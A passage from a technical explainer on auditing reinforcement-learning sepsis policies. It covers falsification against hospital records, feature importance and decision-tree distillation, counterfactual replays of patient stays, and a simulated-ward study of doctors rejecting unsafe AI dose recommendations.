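Records can refute a model of patients even when they can't confirm it. An auditor can test the model directly by comparing its transition probabilities with counts from another hospital. Suppose the model gives a survival probability of 0.80 based on 20 patients, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.92. At the second hospital, 120 of 250 patients survive after the same dose in the same state, which gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.54. The intervals don't overlap, so either patients respond differently at the second hospital or doctors there give the dose to different people. In both cases the model's probability doesn't transfer, and the auditor can stop relying on it without knowing which explanation is right.

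The AI Clinician's test on records from 128 other intensive-care units estimated the policy's value but did not check whether the transition table predicted what happened to the patients.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter test that allows for hidden confounding. It starts from the same kind of worst-case limits as the 0.335 to 0.835 computed above. A simulator that predicts 90 per cent survival if all 200 patients get the drug must be wrong, whatever the doctors knew, because at least 33 of them died on it. The method needs only independent patient records, and it looks for predictions that fall outside the possible range by more than chance would explain. Cornish and colleagues applied it to the Pulse Physiology Engine, which simulates the human body, and compared its predictions for sepsis with MIMIC-III records. They present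 the method as a search for errors, because no amount of such data can certify that a simulator is correct without assumptions about confounding.

In the example, a model that predicts 0.67 under the drug passes, even though the true value is 0.775 and the model ranks the two choices in the wrong order.

ICU-Sepsis would pass every one-step version of this test on the records from which Choudhary and colleagues built it. The proportion of treated patients who survive always lies between the limits, because using it as the estimate amounts to assuming that untreated patients would have done as well as treated ones. A test that the model could fail needs records from another hospital or predictions several steps ahead, which also depend on the Markov assumption. But the limits widen with each step, so the most promising tests use short sequences of common doses, such as two or three blocks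 of moderate fluid without a vasopressor. The records can rule out almost no predictions about rare doses, where a mistake in the model could do the most harm.

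## Which patient features drive the doses

Suppose one network raises fluid when blood pressure is low, and another raises it when the patient has recently had a lot of fluid. If each of the 713 clusters in ICU-Sepsis has both features or neither, the two networks give the same doses, and Storm computes the same survival probability for both. They would still give different doses to a real patient who had low pressure and had received no fluid.

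Gross used feature pruning and permutation importance to find out which readings his verified policy depends on. Other researchers have copied sepsis policies into decision trees, which people can read directly.

### Removing one input

The policy's network receives 47 readings, f₁ to f₄₇. Each of the 512 neurons in its first layer multiplies every reading by a weight and adds up the results. For neuron *j*, the sum is

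W(j,1) × f₁ + W(j,2) × f₂ + … + W(j,47) × f₄₇,

plus a constant. Feature pruning removes one reading from all of these sums:

1. Choose feature *i* and set W(j,i) to zero for all 512 neurons.
2. Run the altered network on the model's states and build the induced chain again.
3. Have Storm compute the new survival probability and subtract it from the original 0.8751.
4. Restore the weights and repeat with the next feature.

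The model's patients and the effects of each dose stay the same, so any change in survival comes from the network's choices. If survival fell to 0.85 without lactate, lactate would score about 0.025.

The scores have a narrow range. In the baselines that Choudhary and colleagues computed, random doses gave a survival of 0.78. A network whose doses had nothing to do with the patient would therefore lose only about 0.10, so a fall of 0.02 is about a fifth of that loss. The network may still use a feature whose score is near zero, because pruning may change the dose in many states where the old and new doses have almost the same survival.

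Setting a feature's weights to zero has the same effect as setting its reading to zero for every patient. Choudhary and colleagues publish the cluster centres on a normalised scale, where zero usually stands for the average. Pruning age on such a scale gives every patient the average age, whereas on the original scale it would give every patient an age of zero. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the network's inputs.

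Pruning a feature also differs from training a new network without it. The cluster centres would almost certainly still differ in the other 46 readings, so a new network could memorise the same doses and reach 0.8751 again. A large fall after pruning therefore shows that this network depends on the feature, but not that the feature is necessary for choosing those doses.

### Shuffling one feature

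Permutation importance leaves the network intact and counts how often its dose changes. Gross computed it separately for each state, which gets around Jeter and colleagues' objection to rankings that cover all patients at once. For one state and one feature, the method works roughly like this:

1. Record the dose that the network gives in the state.
2. Replace the feature's value with its value in another state, chosen at random, and leave the other 46 readings alone.
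3. Check whether the dose changes.
4. Repeat many times. The share of changed doses is the feature's importance in that state.

In this invented example, each feature goes through 100 replacements in two states:

| Feature replaced | Changed doses in state 212 | Changed doses in state 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 62 | 31 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 20 | 30 |
| Lactate | 15 | 29 |

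Fluid ranks first in both states. In state 212 it affects the dose far more than the other readings do, but in state 300 the dose depends on all three readings about equally. A list of top-ranked features would not show this difference.

### Asking questions about importance

COOL-MC can turn the ranking into labels, just as it does with high SOFA scores. It attaches a label to every state in which a given feature ranks first. The fluid feature is called *input_4hourly*, so for the two invented states the label and a query would be

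```
label "imp_input_4hourly" = s=212 | s=300;

P=? [ F "imp_input_4hourly" ]
```

The query returns the probability that a patient ever enters a state in which recent fluid matters most to the dose. For the trained policy, Gross found a probability of 1.0.

This number adds little. Fluid ranks first in 93.4 per cent of the 717 states, and a patient under the best policy passes through about eleven states on average, so almost any label that common would have a probability close to 1.

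The result of 1.0 is slightly higher than expected. If 6.6 per cent of patients start in a state without the label, and about one patient in eleven goes straight from a typical state to survival or death, then about 0.6 per cent of patients should never reach a labelled state, and the result should be 0.994. One possible explanation is that the artificial initial state or the states that end a stay also have the label, which would make the property true of every patient by construction. The published table of cluster centres has a row for each of the 716 original states, including the end states, so the method could compute a ranking for the end states even though no treatment decision remains. Gross does not say whether he excluded these states.

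Importance labels are more useful in combination with others. For example,

```
P=? [ F ("low_bp" & "fl0_vp0" & "imp_input_4hourly") ]
```

is the probability that a patient at some point has low blood pressure and receives neither treatment, in a state where the dose depends most on recent fluid. If it came out at 0.15, an auditor would have a specific group of states to show to clinicians.

### A policy that continues past doses?

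*input_4hourly* ranked first under both methods. Pruning it reduced survival more than pruning any other feature, and shuffling it changed the dose most often in about 670 of the 717 states. Gross infers that the policy may have learned an "autoregressive" rule, which continues or adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that the policy relies "almost entirely" on prior dosing. He worries that an autoregressive rule works in the model, where past doses and the patient's condition are correlated, but could fail where they are not.

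The agreement between pruning and shuffling is good evidence that this network's output responds strongly to the fluid reading. But there are several reasons not to assume that the network follows a rule of continuing past doses.

Neither method shows the direction of the effect. A policy that gives more fluid to patients who have just had a lot could produce the same ranking as one that gives them less. Giving less would be sensible practice, since doctors also consider how much fluid a patient has already received. Sun and Tang include earlier treatments in the history from which their network builds the patient's state. To find the direction, Gross could raise the fluid reading step by step in each state and record whether the recommended fluid level goes up or down.

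The ranking also depends on what counts as a changed dose. In 67.7 per cent of states, the policy gives no vasopressor and either no fluid or one of the two highest fluid levels. Its doses therefore differ mostly in fluid, so a feature that mainly affects the vasopressor is less likely to rank first. Counting changes in fluid and vasopressor separately would correct this. It would also show whether the recorded vasopressor dose, another of the 47 features, drives the next one, as expected if the policy generally tends to continue past treatment.

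### Readings that stand in for each other

The severity of a patient's illness affects many of the 47 readings at once. The SOFA score, for instance, partly summarises other readings in the list. If the network uses several readings that rise and fall together, removing one changes little because the others carry the same information.

Suppose a network chooses fluid according to the score

0.5 × (A + B + C) + 0.8 × F,

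where A, B and C measure how far three blood pressure readings are below normal, and F is recent fluid. For a patient with a value of 1 on all four, removing F lowers the score by 0.8 and removing A lowers it by only 0.5, so fluid ranks first. Removing all three pressure readings lowers the score by 1.5. This network depends on blood pressure almost twice as much as on fluid, but a method that tests one feature at a time ranks them in the opposite order.

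Gross could test for this by pruning whole groups of related readings. He mentions age-related features as a possible group but reports only the effects of pruning single features. If removing all the signs of circulation and organ function together lowered survival much less than removing the fluid reading, his interpretation would be considerably stronger.

Because the features are correlated, both methods also give the network inputs describing patients who could not exist. A shuffle can combine the blood pressure and lactate of a healthy patient with the fluid of someone in septic shock. If the readings include total fluid since admission, it can produce a patient who received more in the last four hours than during the whole stay. The network was trained on about 700 cluster centres, so its output for such a patient depends on how it interpolates between them. An alternative test would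 exchange fluid values only between states with similar blood pressure and SOFA scores. If the importance of fluid then fell sharply, much of it came from combinations that never occur.

The network can fill those gaps differently from one training run to the next. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare* examined another type of sepsis policy and found that changing the input features, the time step, the reward or the random seed could significantly change what the program learned. Gross reports the ranking for one network. Training twenty networks on the same doses from different random starts would take little compute with so few examples and would show whether fluid ranks first every time.

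### Which four hours does the fluid reading cover?

It is still unclear which time window *input_4hourly* covers. Gross takes it to cover the previous window, but if it covers the same window as the action, the network's input already includes the fluid dose it is meant to choose, and its reliance on fluid reflects a fault in the data rather than in the policy.

The published descriptions make the data fault plausible but don't settle whether it occurred, so it remains an inference. Choudhary and colleagues mention no shift between measurements and doses, and according to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, the AI Clinician's state includes the fluids and vasopressors the patient received. In contrast, Sun and Tang build each state from one time window and take the action from the next, much as the study of misaligned time windows proposes.

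A fault of this kind would explain the finding well. If the treatment patients received in the window is also the recorded action, then in a cluster that averaged 700 millilitres, most patients received the top fluid level, which starts at 530. Few lower doses would reach the required 20 uses, so the best dose Storm could find would nearly always include the top fluid level. A network trained to copy the doses Storm selected would then learn that a high fluid reading means a high fluid dose. Blood pressure and lactate could add little, because the clustering had already sorted patients by treatment.

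Something similar could happen even if the reading does cover the previous window. Doctors often continue a treatment, so states with a lot of earlier fluid will contain many high doses and few low ones. The model excludes rare doses, which leaves mostly high doses available in those states, and any policy trained on it will appear to continue past dosing. This pattern would come from the doctors and the exclusion rule.

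The public ICU-Sepsis files allow a test, without patient records, of whether the fluid feature covers the same window as the action or the previous one. Fluid volumes can't be negative, so a cluster whose average is at the very bottom of the scale must consist almost entirely of patients who received no fluid in the window the feature covers. If that is the action's window, the cluster's admissible doses should include none with fluid. If it is the previous window, some of these clusters should list doses with fluid, because doctors start fluid in patients who have had none. A cluster has about 317 rows on average, so a dose would reach the threshold if doctors gave it to only 6 or 7 per cent of the patients there. The code that builds the table would show definitively which window the feature covers.

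### What would happen at the bedside

If the data fault is real, it could produce the behaviour that Gross fears. When a program recommends a dose at four o'clock, nobody yet knows how much fluid the patient will receive by eight, so a hospital would have to enter the amount given from noon to four. A network that had learned to match the fluid dose to this input would then repeat the previous dose. A patient who received 600 millilitres in one window would get the top dose level again in the next, and at least 3.2 litres over 24 hours. A patient who had received no fluid might continue to get none, however high the lactate rose.

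Model checking cannot reveal this loop in the current model because the fluid reading, like the recorded vasopressor dose, is a fixed average for each state, so the network never receives its own last dose. For example, if the policy chooses the maximum fluid dose and the simulated patient moves to a cluster with an average of 40 millilitres, the network receives 40 as the recent fluid. An auditor could check for the loop by adding a variable for the previous fluid level, like the one described earlier for vasopressors, and feeding its value to the network in place of the cluster average.

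The right correction depends on the cause. Gross suggests retraining with a different loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network relies less on the fluid feature. This could help if the policy had learned from sound data to rely too much on that feature. It would not fix misaligned records, because the clusters, admissible doses and transition probabilities would still contain the error. The modeller would have to shift the measurements and rebuild the model.

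Whatever the cause, the survival probability did not indicate a problem. The policy had reached the highest value possible in the model, so no other policy could have exposed a weakness by scoring better. Ren and Liao audited MedDT by changing its inputs and also found a problem that the usual scores had missed. In their abstract for the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), they call for such counterfactual audits to become a necessary part of evaluating medical reinforcement learning.

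### Copying a policy into a decision tree

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a policy so that people can study it. Making one is called distillation. For a decision tree, the usual procedure is this:

1. Run the policy on many sets of patient readings and record its doses.
2. Find the feature and threshold that best separate the different doses, and split the cases there.
3. Split each of the resulting groups in the same way, up to a chosen depth.
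4. Give each final group, or leaf, the dose that is most common in it.
5. Measure the tree's fidelity, the share of new cases in which it gives the same dose as the policy.

A small invented tree might look like this:

```
fluid over four hours below 50 ml?
    yes: lactate below 2?
        yes: no treatment
        no:  moderate fluid
    no:  mean arterial pressure below 65?
        yes: high fluid and low vasopressor
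        no:  high fluid
```

The tree shows the direction of each effect and the value at which the dose changes, which an importance ranking does not. If the amount of fluid given recently drove most doses, it would probably appear at the top of the tree, and a clinician could see whether patients who had already received more fluid are then given higher or lower doses. Correlated readings are still a problem, because the tree may split on one of several features that would have worked equally well.

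The random forest behind the AI Clinician's feature ranking was also a surrogate, but it had too many trees for a person to read. Komorowski and colleagues' ranking doesn't show how often the forest predicts the policy correctly. If the forest were right 80 per cent of the time, the ranking would describe a policy that differs from the AI Clinician in one decision out of five. The forest also predicted only whether the policy would give a drug, so the ranking may not apply to the choice between a low dose and a high one.

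Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), used single, shallow trees instead. They trained deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each treatment, on MIMIC-III records, then distilled the learned policies into trees by three methods they call greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression. As these terms are normally used, a greedy tree copies the network's top choice, a probabilistic tree copies its probabilities for all the actions, and a Q-regression tree copies its estimated values. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998, differing from the networks in at most two decisions per thousand. At that rate, about 2.6 per cent of patients would receive at least one different dose over a stay of 13 decisions, if the differences were independent.

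A tree with five levels of splits has at most 32 leaves, so if one matches a network almost perfectly, the network's policy must be simple on those data.

The policies of Lan and colleagues also agreed with clinicians more often, with agreement rising from 0.231 to 0.906, after they added a training term that rewards imitating the recorded doses. The new term was bound to raise agreement somewhat, but 0.906 is remarkably high for decisions on which doctors differ so much. Such agreement would be easier to achieve if most windows contained the same treatment, or if the inputs included the dose from the same window. The second possibility is only a conjecture, and inspecting the top splits of the trees could help test it.

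### Fidelity and survival

Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, although some matter much more than others. Suppose one tree disagrees with its policy on 5 per cent of decisions, and each disagreement lowers the probability of survival by 0.002. Another tree disagrees on only 1 per cent, but each disagreement lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.50. The average loss per decision is 0.0001 for the first tree and 0.003 for the second, so the tree with higher fidelity has 30 times the loss.

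*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) addresses this problem by building the tree to maximise total reward instead of the number of matching actions. The tree can then use its limited splits where the choice of action matters most. For sepsis, such a tree would still inherit any errors in the estimated rewards.

COOL-MC could measure how much distillation lowers the survival probability, because it can build the induced chain of any function that turns readings into doses. An auditor would pass the tree to COOL-MC in place of the network and compare its survival probability with the network's 0.8751. Reproducing Gross's policy exactly might take hundreds of leaves, especially if some of its doses are best only because of chance in the records. But if a tree with 32 leaves reached 0.86, doctors could review all 32 rules, and the loss of 0.015 would be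 small compared with the uncertainty in the model's probabilities. That tree would be a better candidate for clinical use than the network, and nobody would need a separate method to explain its doses.

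## What would have happened under another treatment

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis, and a review finds that a learned policy would have given a higher vasopressor dose than the doctors did. The hospital wants to know whether the higher dose would have saved this patient. It can't learn this from a survival probability computed with Storm, which is a prediction for all future patients who pass through the same states. A question about how one patient would have fared under a different treatment, when the actual outcome is already known, is a *counterfactual*, and that outcome is part of the evidence. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) compares such questions with malpractice cases, where establishing fault requires showing that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach of standard care.

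### Replaying a stay

To answer a counterfactual question, researchers rewrite the MDP as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a random factor. For a treatment model, the equations are

a = π(s) and s′ = f(s, a, u),

where *u* stands for everything that affects the next state apart from the present state and the treatment. Once *u* has a value, nothing random remains. The calculation has three steps:

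1. Find the values of *u* at each time step that could have produced what happened to the patient.
2. Replace the doctors' treatment with the alternative.
3. Run the equations again from the first change, with the same values of *u*.

The replayed stay matches the record exactly until the treatments differ. After that, the patient may enter different states, but the random factors at each time step are still those inferred from the record.

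These models usually assume that the random factors at different steps are independent. If a patient has responded badly to a vasopressor twice, a doctor who knew this would consider it when predicting the response to a third dose. In the replay, the earlier responses affect that prediction only if the recorded state reflects them.

### The same probabilities, different answers

Suppose that in some state 60 per cent of patients survive on a low vasopressor dose and 70 per cent on a high one. A patient received the low dose and died. Let *u* be a random number between 0 and 100, and let a patient on the low dose survive if *u* is below 60. The patient who died therefore had a *u* between 60 and 100. Whether the high dose would have helped depends on how *u* affects survival on that dose, and several rules fit the 70 per cent:

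| On the high dose, a patient survives if | Survival among all patients | Survival among those who died on the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| *u* is below 70 | 70% | 25% |
| a separate random number is below 70 | 70% | 70% |
| *u* is above 30 | 70% | 100% |

Of every 100 patients, 40 would die on the low dose. Under the rule in the top row, the high dose saves 10 of those 40 and harms nobody. Under the rule in the bottom row, it saves all 40 but kills 30 others who would have survived on the low dose. Even a perfect trial with millions of patients could not show which rule is correct, because no patient can receive both doses at the same moment.

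Comparing averages doesn't help either. Oberst and Sontag prove that the average counterfactual result over all observed patients equals the ordinary prediction for the new policy. In the example, that average is 70 per cent under every rule. An auditor can check it against other estimates, but can't use it to tell which patients the new policy would have saved.

Assuming *monotonicity* gives a single answer of 25 per cent. Monotonicity means that if the high dose is better on average, it never kills anyone whom the low dose would have saved. This assumption cannot be tested, and it may be false for vasopressors, since a high dose can disturb the heart rhythm of a patient who would have managed on a lower one.

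### The Gumbel-max assumption

Monotonicity covers only two outcomes, whereas a sepsis model has many possible next states. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four. With clinical labels added, it looks like this:

| Next state | Treatment given | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Worse | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Dead | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The patient's condition did not change. Under one set of equations that fits these probabilities, the alternative treatment would certainly have made the patient worse, and under another it would certainly have killed the patient. The first result is odd because the alternative makes "worse" less likely and does not alter the probability of "unchanged".

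Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. The outcome can switch from the observed one to another only if the alternative treatment multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Here the factor is 1 for the observed outcome, "unchanged", 0.83 for "worse" and 2.5 for "dead", so the outcome could have been "dead" but not "worse".

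The Gumbel-max model is a set of equations that satisfies this condition. For each possible next state, it draws a random bonus *g* from a bell-like, lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The patient moves to the state with the highest total:

s′ = the state with the largest value of log p(s, a, s′) + g(s′).

This reproduces the transition probabilities exactly. To replay a step, a program draws many sets of bonuses, discards those that would not have led to the observed state, and reuses the rest with the alternative treatment's probabilities. In the four-state example, the patient has a probability of about 0.77 of staying unchanged and about 0.23 of dying. In the two-dose example, the answer is 25 per cent, because counterfactual stability implies monotonicity when there are two outcomes.

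The model is convenient, since it works with any table of transition probabilities. But no data can show that patients' bodies follow it.

### A simulated ward with a missing measurement

Oberst and Sontag tested the method on the simple sepsis simulator that Lally and colleagues later used for their interval models. The simulator has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen concentration and glucose) and three treatments (antibiotics, a vasopressor and mechanical ventilation). Each treatment can be on or off, which gives eight actions. One patient in five has diabetes, and diabetic patients' glucose fluctuates more. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are abnormal, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped.

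The simulated doctors followed the best possible policy, except for a random action 5 per cent of the time. Oberst and Sontag recorded 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each and hid glucose and diabetes from the records. They then estimated a model from the remaining data and computed the best policy for that model. With a reward of 1 for discharge, −1 for death and 0 for neither, the averages over 100 repetitions were as follows:

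| | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated doctors | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| New policy, weighted importance sampling | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| New policy, predicted by the estimated model | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| New policy, true result | −0.27 | −0.19 |

The new policy scored higher than the doctors on both estimates, although it actually performed much worse. Hiding the variables was only part of the problem, since the policy also failed when nothing was hidden. A thousand patients is a small sample for a model with 1,440 states, and Oberst and Sontag say it is hard to separate the effects of confounding and small samples.

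The counterfactual replays were just as optimistic on average, because they used the same faulty model. They had the advantage of identifying particular patients. For about 10 per cent of the patients, the record ended in death but the replay usually ended in discharge. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The estimated model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose variable and most patients with three normal vital signs went home once treatment stopped.

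The replay was wrong about the patient, but a reviewer with the full chart could have found the error. That makes the method a good way to choose charts for review, though it works only if the missing information is somewhere in the chart and the reviewer recognises its importance.

### Counterfactual questions in a temporal logic

PCTL properties concern what a model will do from now on under one policy. Kazemi and Paoletti (2022), in *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes*, extend the logic so that a property can also refer to a recorded path and a change of policy in the past. They call the result PCFTL, for probabilistic counterfactual temporal logic. Its main operator has the form

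I@t . P(φ),

which is the probability of φ if the change *I* had taken effect *t* steps before the end of the record. With *t* = 0 it is a prediction under a new policy, and if *I* is also empty it is the ordinary PCTL operator.

Suppose a simulated sepsis patient has died after ten steps of treatment under policy *π*. An auditor wants to know whether the patient would have lived if policy *π′* had taken over five steps earlier. Kazemi and Paoletti tested the logic only on grid worlds, in which a program moves around a board, but in their notation the query would be

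```
{π ← π'}@5 . P=? [ G[0,5] !"died" ]
```

`G[0,5]` means "at every step from 0 to 5", counted from the moment of the change. Replacing it with `G[0,10]` would follow the patient five steps past the end of the record. The record has no observations for those extra steps, so the program draws new random factors instead of inferring them. The longer window matters when a treatment only postpones a death, because a replay that stops with the record would count the patient as saved.

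Another operator gives the difference between two policies. Replaying both policies with the same random factors cancels out much of the chance variation, so the estimate needs fewer simulations.

Unlike Storm's calculations, these answers come from sampling and can be wrong by chance. To check a probability against a threshold, the program simulates replays until it has enough evidence to decide. In the grid worlds this took at most 125 replays per question, partly because the test was lenient. For requirements on a single policy, the test allowed roughly a 20 per cent chance of accepting a policy whose true probability was 2 percentage points below the threshold. An audit of a medical policy would need a much stricter test and therefore more replays.

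### When the record stops mattering

As a replayed patient's states diverge from the recorded patient's, the record has less influence on the replay. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows that under the Gumbel-max assumption this influence can disappear entirely. Suppose that at some step the real patient could have moved only to states 10, 11 or 12, and the replayed patient can move only to states 50 or 51. The real patient's outcome then affects only the bonuses for states 10 to 12. The replay draws new bonuses for 50 and 51, so its result is the prediction any patient in the replayed patient's current state would get.

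Kazemi and colleagues allow only replays that the record still influences, so that the answer stays specific to the individual. The strictest version requires the recorded and replayed patients to have a possible next state in common at every step. A looser version requires only that the replayed patient could reach a point where this is true within *k* steps. They tested this on Oberst and Sontag's simulator with stays of ten steps. The model of permitted replays had 14 states with *k* = 3, 3,477 with *k* = 6, and 6,996 without any restriction.

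A limit of *k* = 3 already allowed the best result for a patient who was neither dead nor discharged at the end, but better outcomes for a patient whose stay ended in catastrophe required a much looser limit. In this simulator, the first few treatments largely determine whether a patient dies, and changing them leads far from the recorded path. Audits after a death are therefore the most likely to present an ordinary prediction as a finding about one patient.

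### The fewest changes that would have helped

All of these methods use one set of equations, usually Gumbel-max. Lally and colleagues instead compute a range that covers the results from every set of equations consistent with the transition probabilities and two assumptions. They also allow for error in the probabilities by starting from an interval MDP.

Searching directly over all the equations is impractical because each value of the random factor fixes a next state for every combination of state and action. Even a model with 4 states and 2 actions has 4⁸, or 65,536, possible patterns. Lally and colleagues derived formulas that need only the probabilities for the recorded state and treatment and for the alternative. With these formulas, computing the ranges for one simulated sepsis patient took about 141 seconds on average. The Gumbel-max version was too slow to run on this model.

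One assumption is counterfactual stability, applied only to the recorded outcome. The other, *counterfactual monotonicity*, requires that the recorded outcome be at least as likely in the replay as in an ordinary prediction, and that outcomes that were possible but did not happen be no more likely.

For the patient who died on the low dose, the formulas give a survival probability between 0.25 and 0.70 on the high dose. If each of the two survival rates could also be wrong by 10 percentage points, the range grows to 0–0.80. The lower limit falls to zero because the high dose might then be worse than the low dose.

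Without the two assumptions, the ranges are often 0 to 1. But counterfactual monotonicity is doubtful in the cases that matter most to an audit. It implies that someone who died after one treatment is no more likely than the average patient to survive on another. Yet a patient who died because a large volume of fluid flooded the lungs seems more likely than average to have survived with less fluid.

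The ranges form a new interval MDP for this one patient, which Lally and colleagues search for the smallest number of treatment changes that would have led to a good enough result. Let *V(s, t, k)* be the best guaranteed reward from state *s* at time *t* with *k* changes left:

V(s, t, k) = max over *a* of [ R(s, a) + min over *μ* of Σ μ(s′) × V(s′, t + 1, k′) ].

As in robust model checking, *μ* is the worst set of next-state probabilities that the ranges allow. If *a* is the treatment the patient received at time *t*, then *k′* = *k*. Otherwise *a* uses up one of the *k* remaining changes, so *k′* = *k* − 1. When *k* = 0, every remaining treatment must be the recorded one. The answer is the smallest initial *k* for which the value at the start reaches a chosen target.

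The minimum number of changes needed depends on the target. In one grid-world example, a single change kept most replays out of a fire but brought none to the goal. Two changes brought over 60 per cent to the goal. For one simulated sepsis patient with a catastrophic outcome, deaths in the replays fell and recoveries rose as the search could make more changes.

The count can also mislead because repeating the recorded treatment never counts as a change, even when the replayed patient is in a different condition. For example, if the patient was given a vasopressor at step 6 for low blood pressure, giving it at the same step in a replay where the pressure is normal counts as "no change". Kazemi and colleagues had criticised an earlier method for the same reason.

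The guarantee comes from the interval MDP. If it contains the true transition probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, as in the sepsis test, then the patient's counterfactual ranges contain the true counterfactual probabilities with at least that confidence. The proposed changes would then reach the target on average, if the two assumptions hold. The patient could still have died under those changes, because the target is only an average. The sepsis rewards run from −1,000 for death to 1,000 for discharge, so if only the final outcome counted, a plan could meet a target of 500 even if a quarter of its replays ended in death.

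In Frozen Lake, a task where a program has to avoid holes in the ice, robust plans, which allow for different causal equations, had an average worst-case value of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for plans based on Gumbel-max. Gumbel-max also often underestimated how many changes were necessary. An auditor who relied on it might conclude that one different dose would have saved a patient when the data do not support this.

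### Using the answer after a death

With a range such as 0.25 to 0.70, a reviewer can't claim that the higher dose would certainly have saved the patient, or tell whether it more likely than not would have. A lower limit of 0.90 would be a strong reason to examine the case. Both conclusions depend on the transition probabilities, which hidden confounding can make wrong in ways these ranges don't cover.

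Even a well-supported counterfactual doesn't show whether the doctors chose well, because the search uses the outcome of the patient's stay, which the doctors could not have known. To judge their decision, an auditor should cut the record off at the moment they made it and compare the model's predictions for the available treatments. If the doctors' choice had the best predicted outcome, they chose well, assuming the model is right, even if another treatment would have saved this patient.

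The same formulas could in principle work on ICU-Sepsis, given the patient's sequence of clusters and doses from MIMIC-III. The ranges would probably be wide, since some transition probabilities are estimated from about 20 records, and an error of 10 points was enough to make the two-dose example uninformative. The last recorded step can also represent weeks of later care, so a replay that changes the final four-hour dose would attribute everything that followed to that dose.

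The simulator avoids these problems only because its designers wrote the rules. It has no fluid treatment, so it can't show whether a patient died of too much or too little fluid. Its vasopressor is either on or off, so it can't compare a low dose with a high one. It also leaves out lactate and kidney function. A patient with three normal vital signs cannot die, however abnormal the fourth is. Lally and colleagues describe a version that requires only three normal vital signs for discharge, so a replay could count a patient as recovered while their glucose is dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag found a similar error by reading the chart.

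## How clinicians respond to unsafe recommendations and explanations

A clinician who takes advice from a policy has to spot a bad recommendation before giving the dose, rather than in a later review of the chart. Developers propose systems such as the AI Clinician as advisers, so the case for their safety rests partly on doctors rejecting dangerous advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in a simulated ward in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

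### The simulated ward

Thirty-eight doctors took part, each with at least two months' experience in adult intensive care. They saw six patients with sepsis in a room with a mannequin they could examine, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart, and a nurse played by a researcher. For each patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and chose again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

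The researchers wrote the recommendations but told the doctors that an AI tool had produced them, and that the tool had done well on past records but had never been tested prospectively. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. "Unsafe" meant an extreme overdose or underdose of one or both treatments, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

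| | After safe advice (152 cases) | After unsafe advice (76 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the recommendation | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in the doctor's fluid dose | 80 ml/hour | 40 ml/hour |
| Average change in the doctor's vasopressor dose (micrograms/kg/minute) | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The abstract reports that doctors rejected unsafe advice in 92 per cent of cases and safe advice in 29 per cent. However, only the 92 per cent figure includes doctors who asked for senior help without rejecting the advice. Excluding them lowers it to 83 per cent. Doctors had also asked for help in 40 per cent of cases before they saw any advice, so the unsafe advice did not prompt all of the requests.

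Junior doctors, with under five years in intensive care, stopped 79 per cent of unsafe recommendations and senior doctors stopped 83 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often (70 per cent against 28), and they either stopped or sought a second opinion on 94 per cent of unsafe recommendations. Their safety record therefore depends on a senior doctor being available.

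Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous recommendation to accepting it. With so few doctors, the true rate of switching could be from about 1 to 17 per cent.

Doctors who reject a recommendation may still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured what fraction of the way each doctor moved from their first dose towards the recommended one, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. If the first dose was sensible, moving the same fraction changes it more when the advice is unsafe, because the recommended dose is further away. For example, moving a fifth of the way towards a vasopressor dose that is 0.5 too high adds 0.1. This may be why vasopressor doses changed eight times as much after unsafe advice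 as after safe advice.

When hazardous advice is rare, most of the recommendations that doctors stop may not be hazardous. In the 2022 hazard study, the original AI Clinician chose a hazardous dose in about 2 per cent of recorded situations. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, then out of 1,000 recommendations they would stop about 17 of the 20 hazardous ones and 284 of the 980 others. Only one stop in 18 would prevent a hazardous dose, and doctors who noticed this might start to stop fewer recommendations. Over a stay of 13 independent decisions, doctors' checks would reduce the share of patients who get at least one hazardous dose from 23 per cent to about 4 per cent.

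The figure could be worse in practice, because the doctors had no time pressure and only one decision to make for each patient. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that such extreme doses may have made unsafe advice easier to catch. They did not test moderately wrong doses.

They also concede that no ground truth exists for the right dose in sepsis, which is a more basic problem. They designed the unsafe recommendations to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and independent intensive-care specialists checked them. The experiment therefore shows that doctors usually reject doses that other doctors consider wrong, but it can't show whether they would reject a harmful dose that looks normal.

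### Do explanations change the dose?

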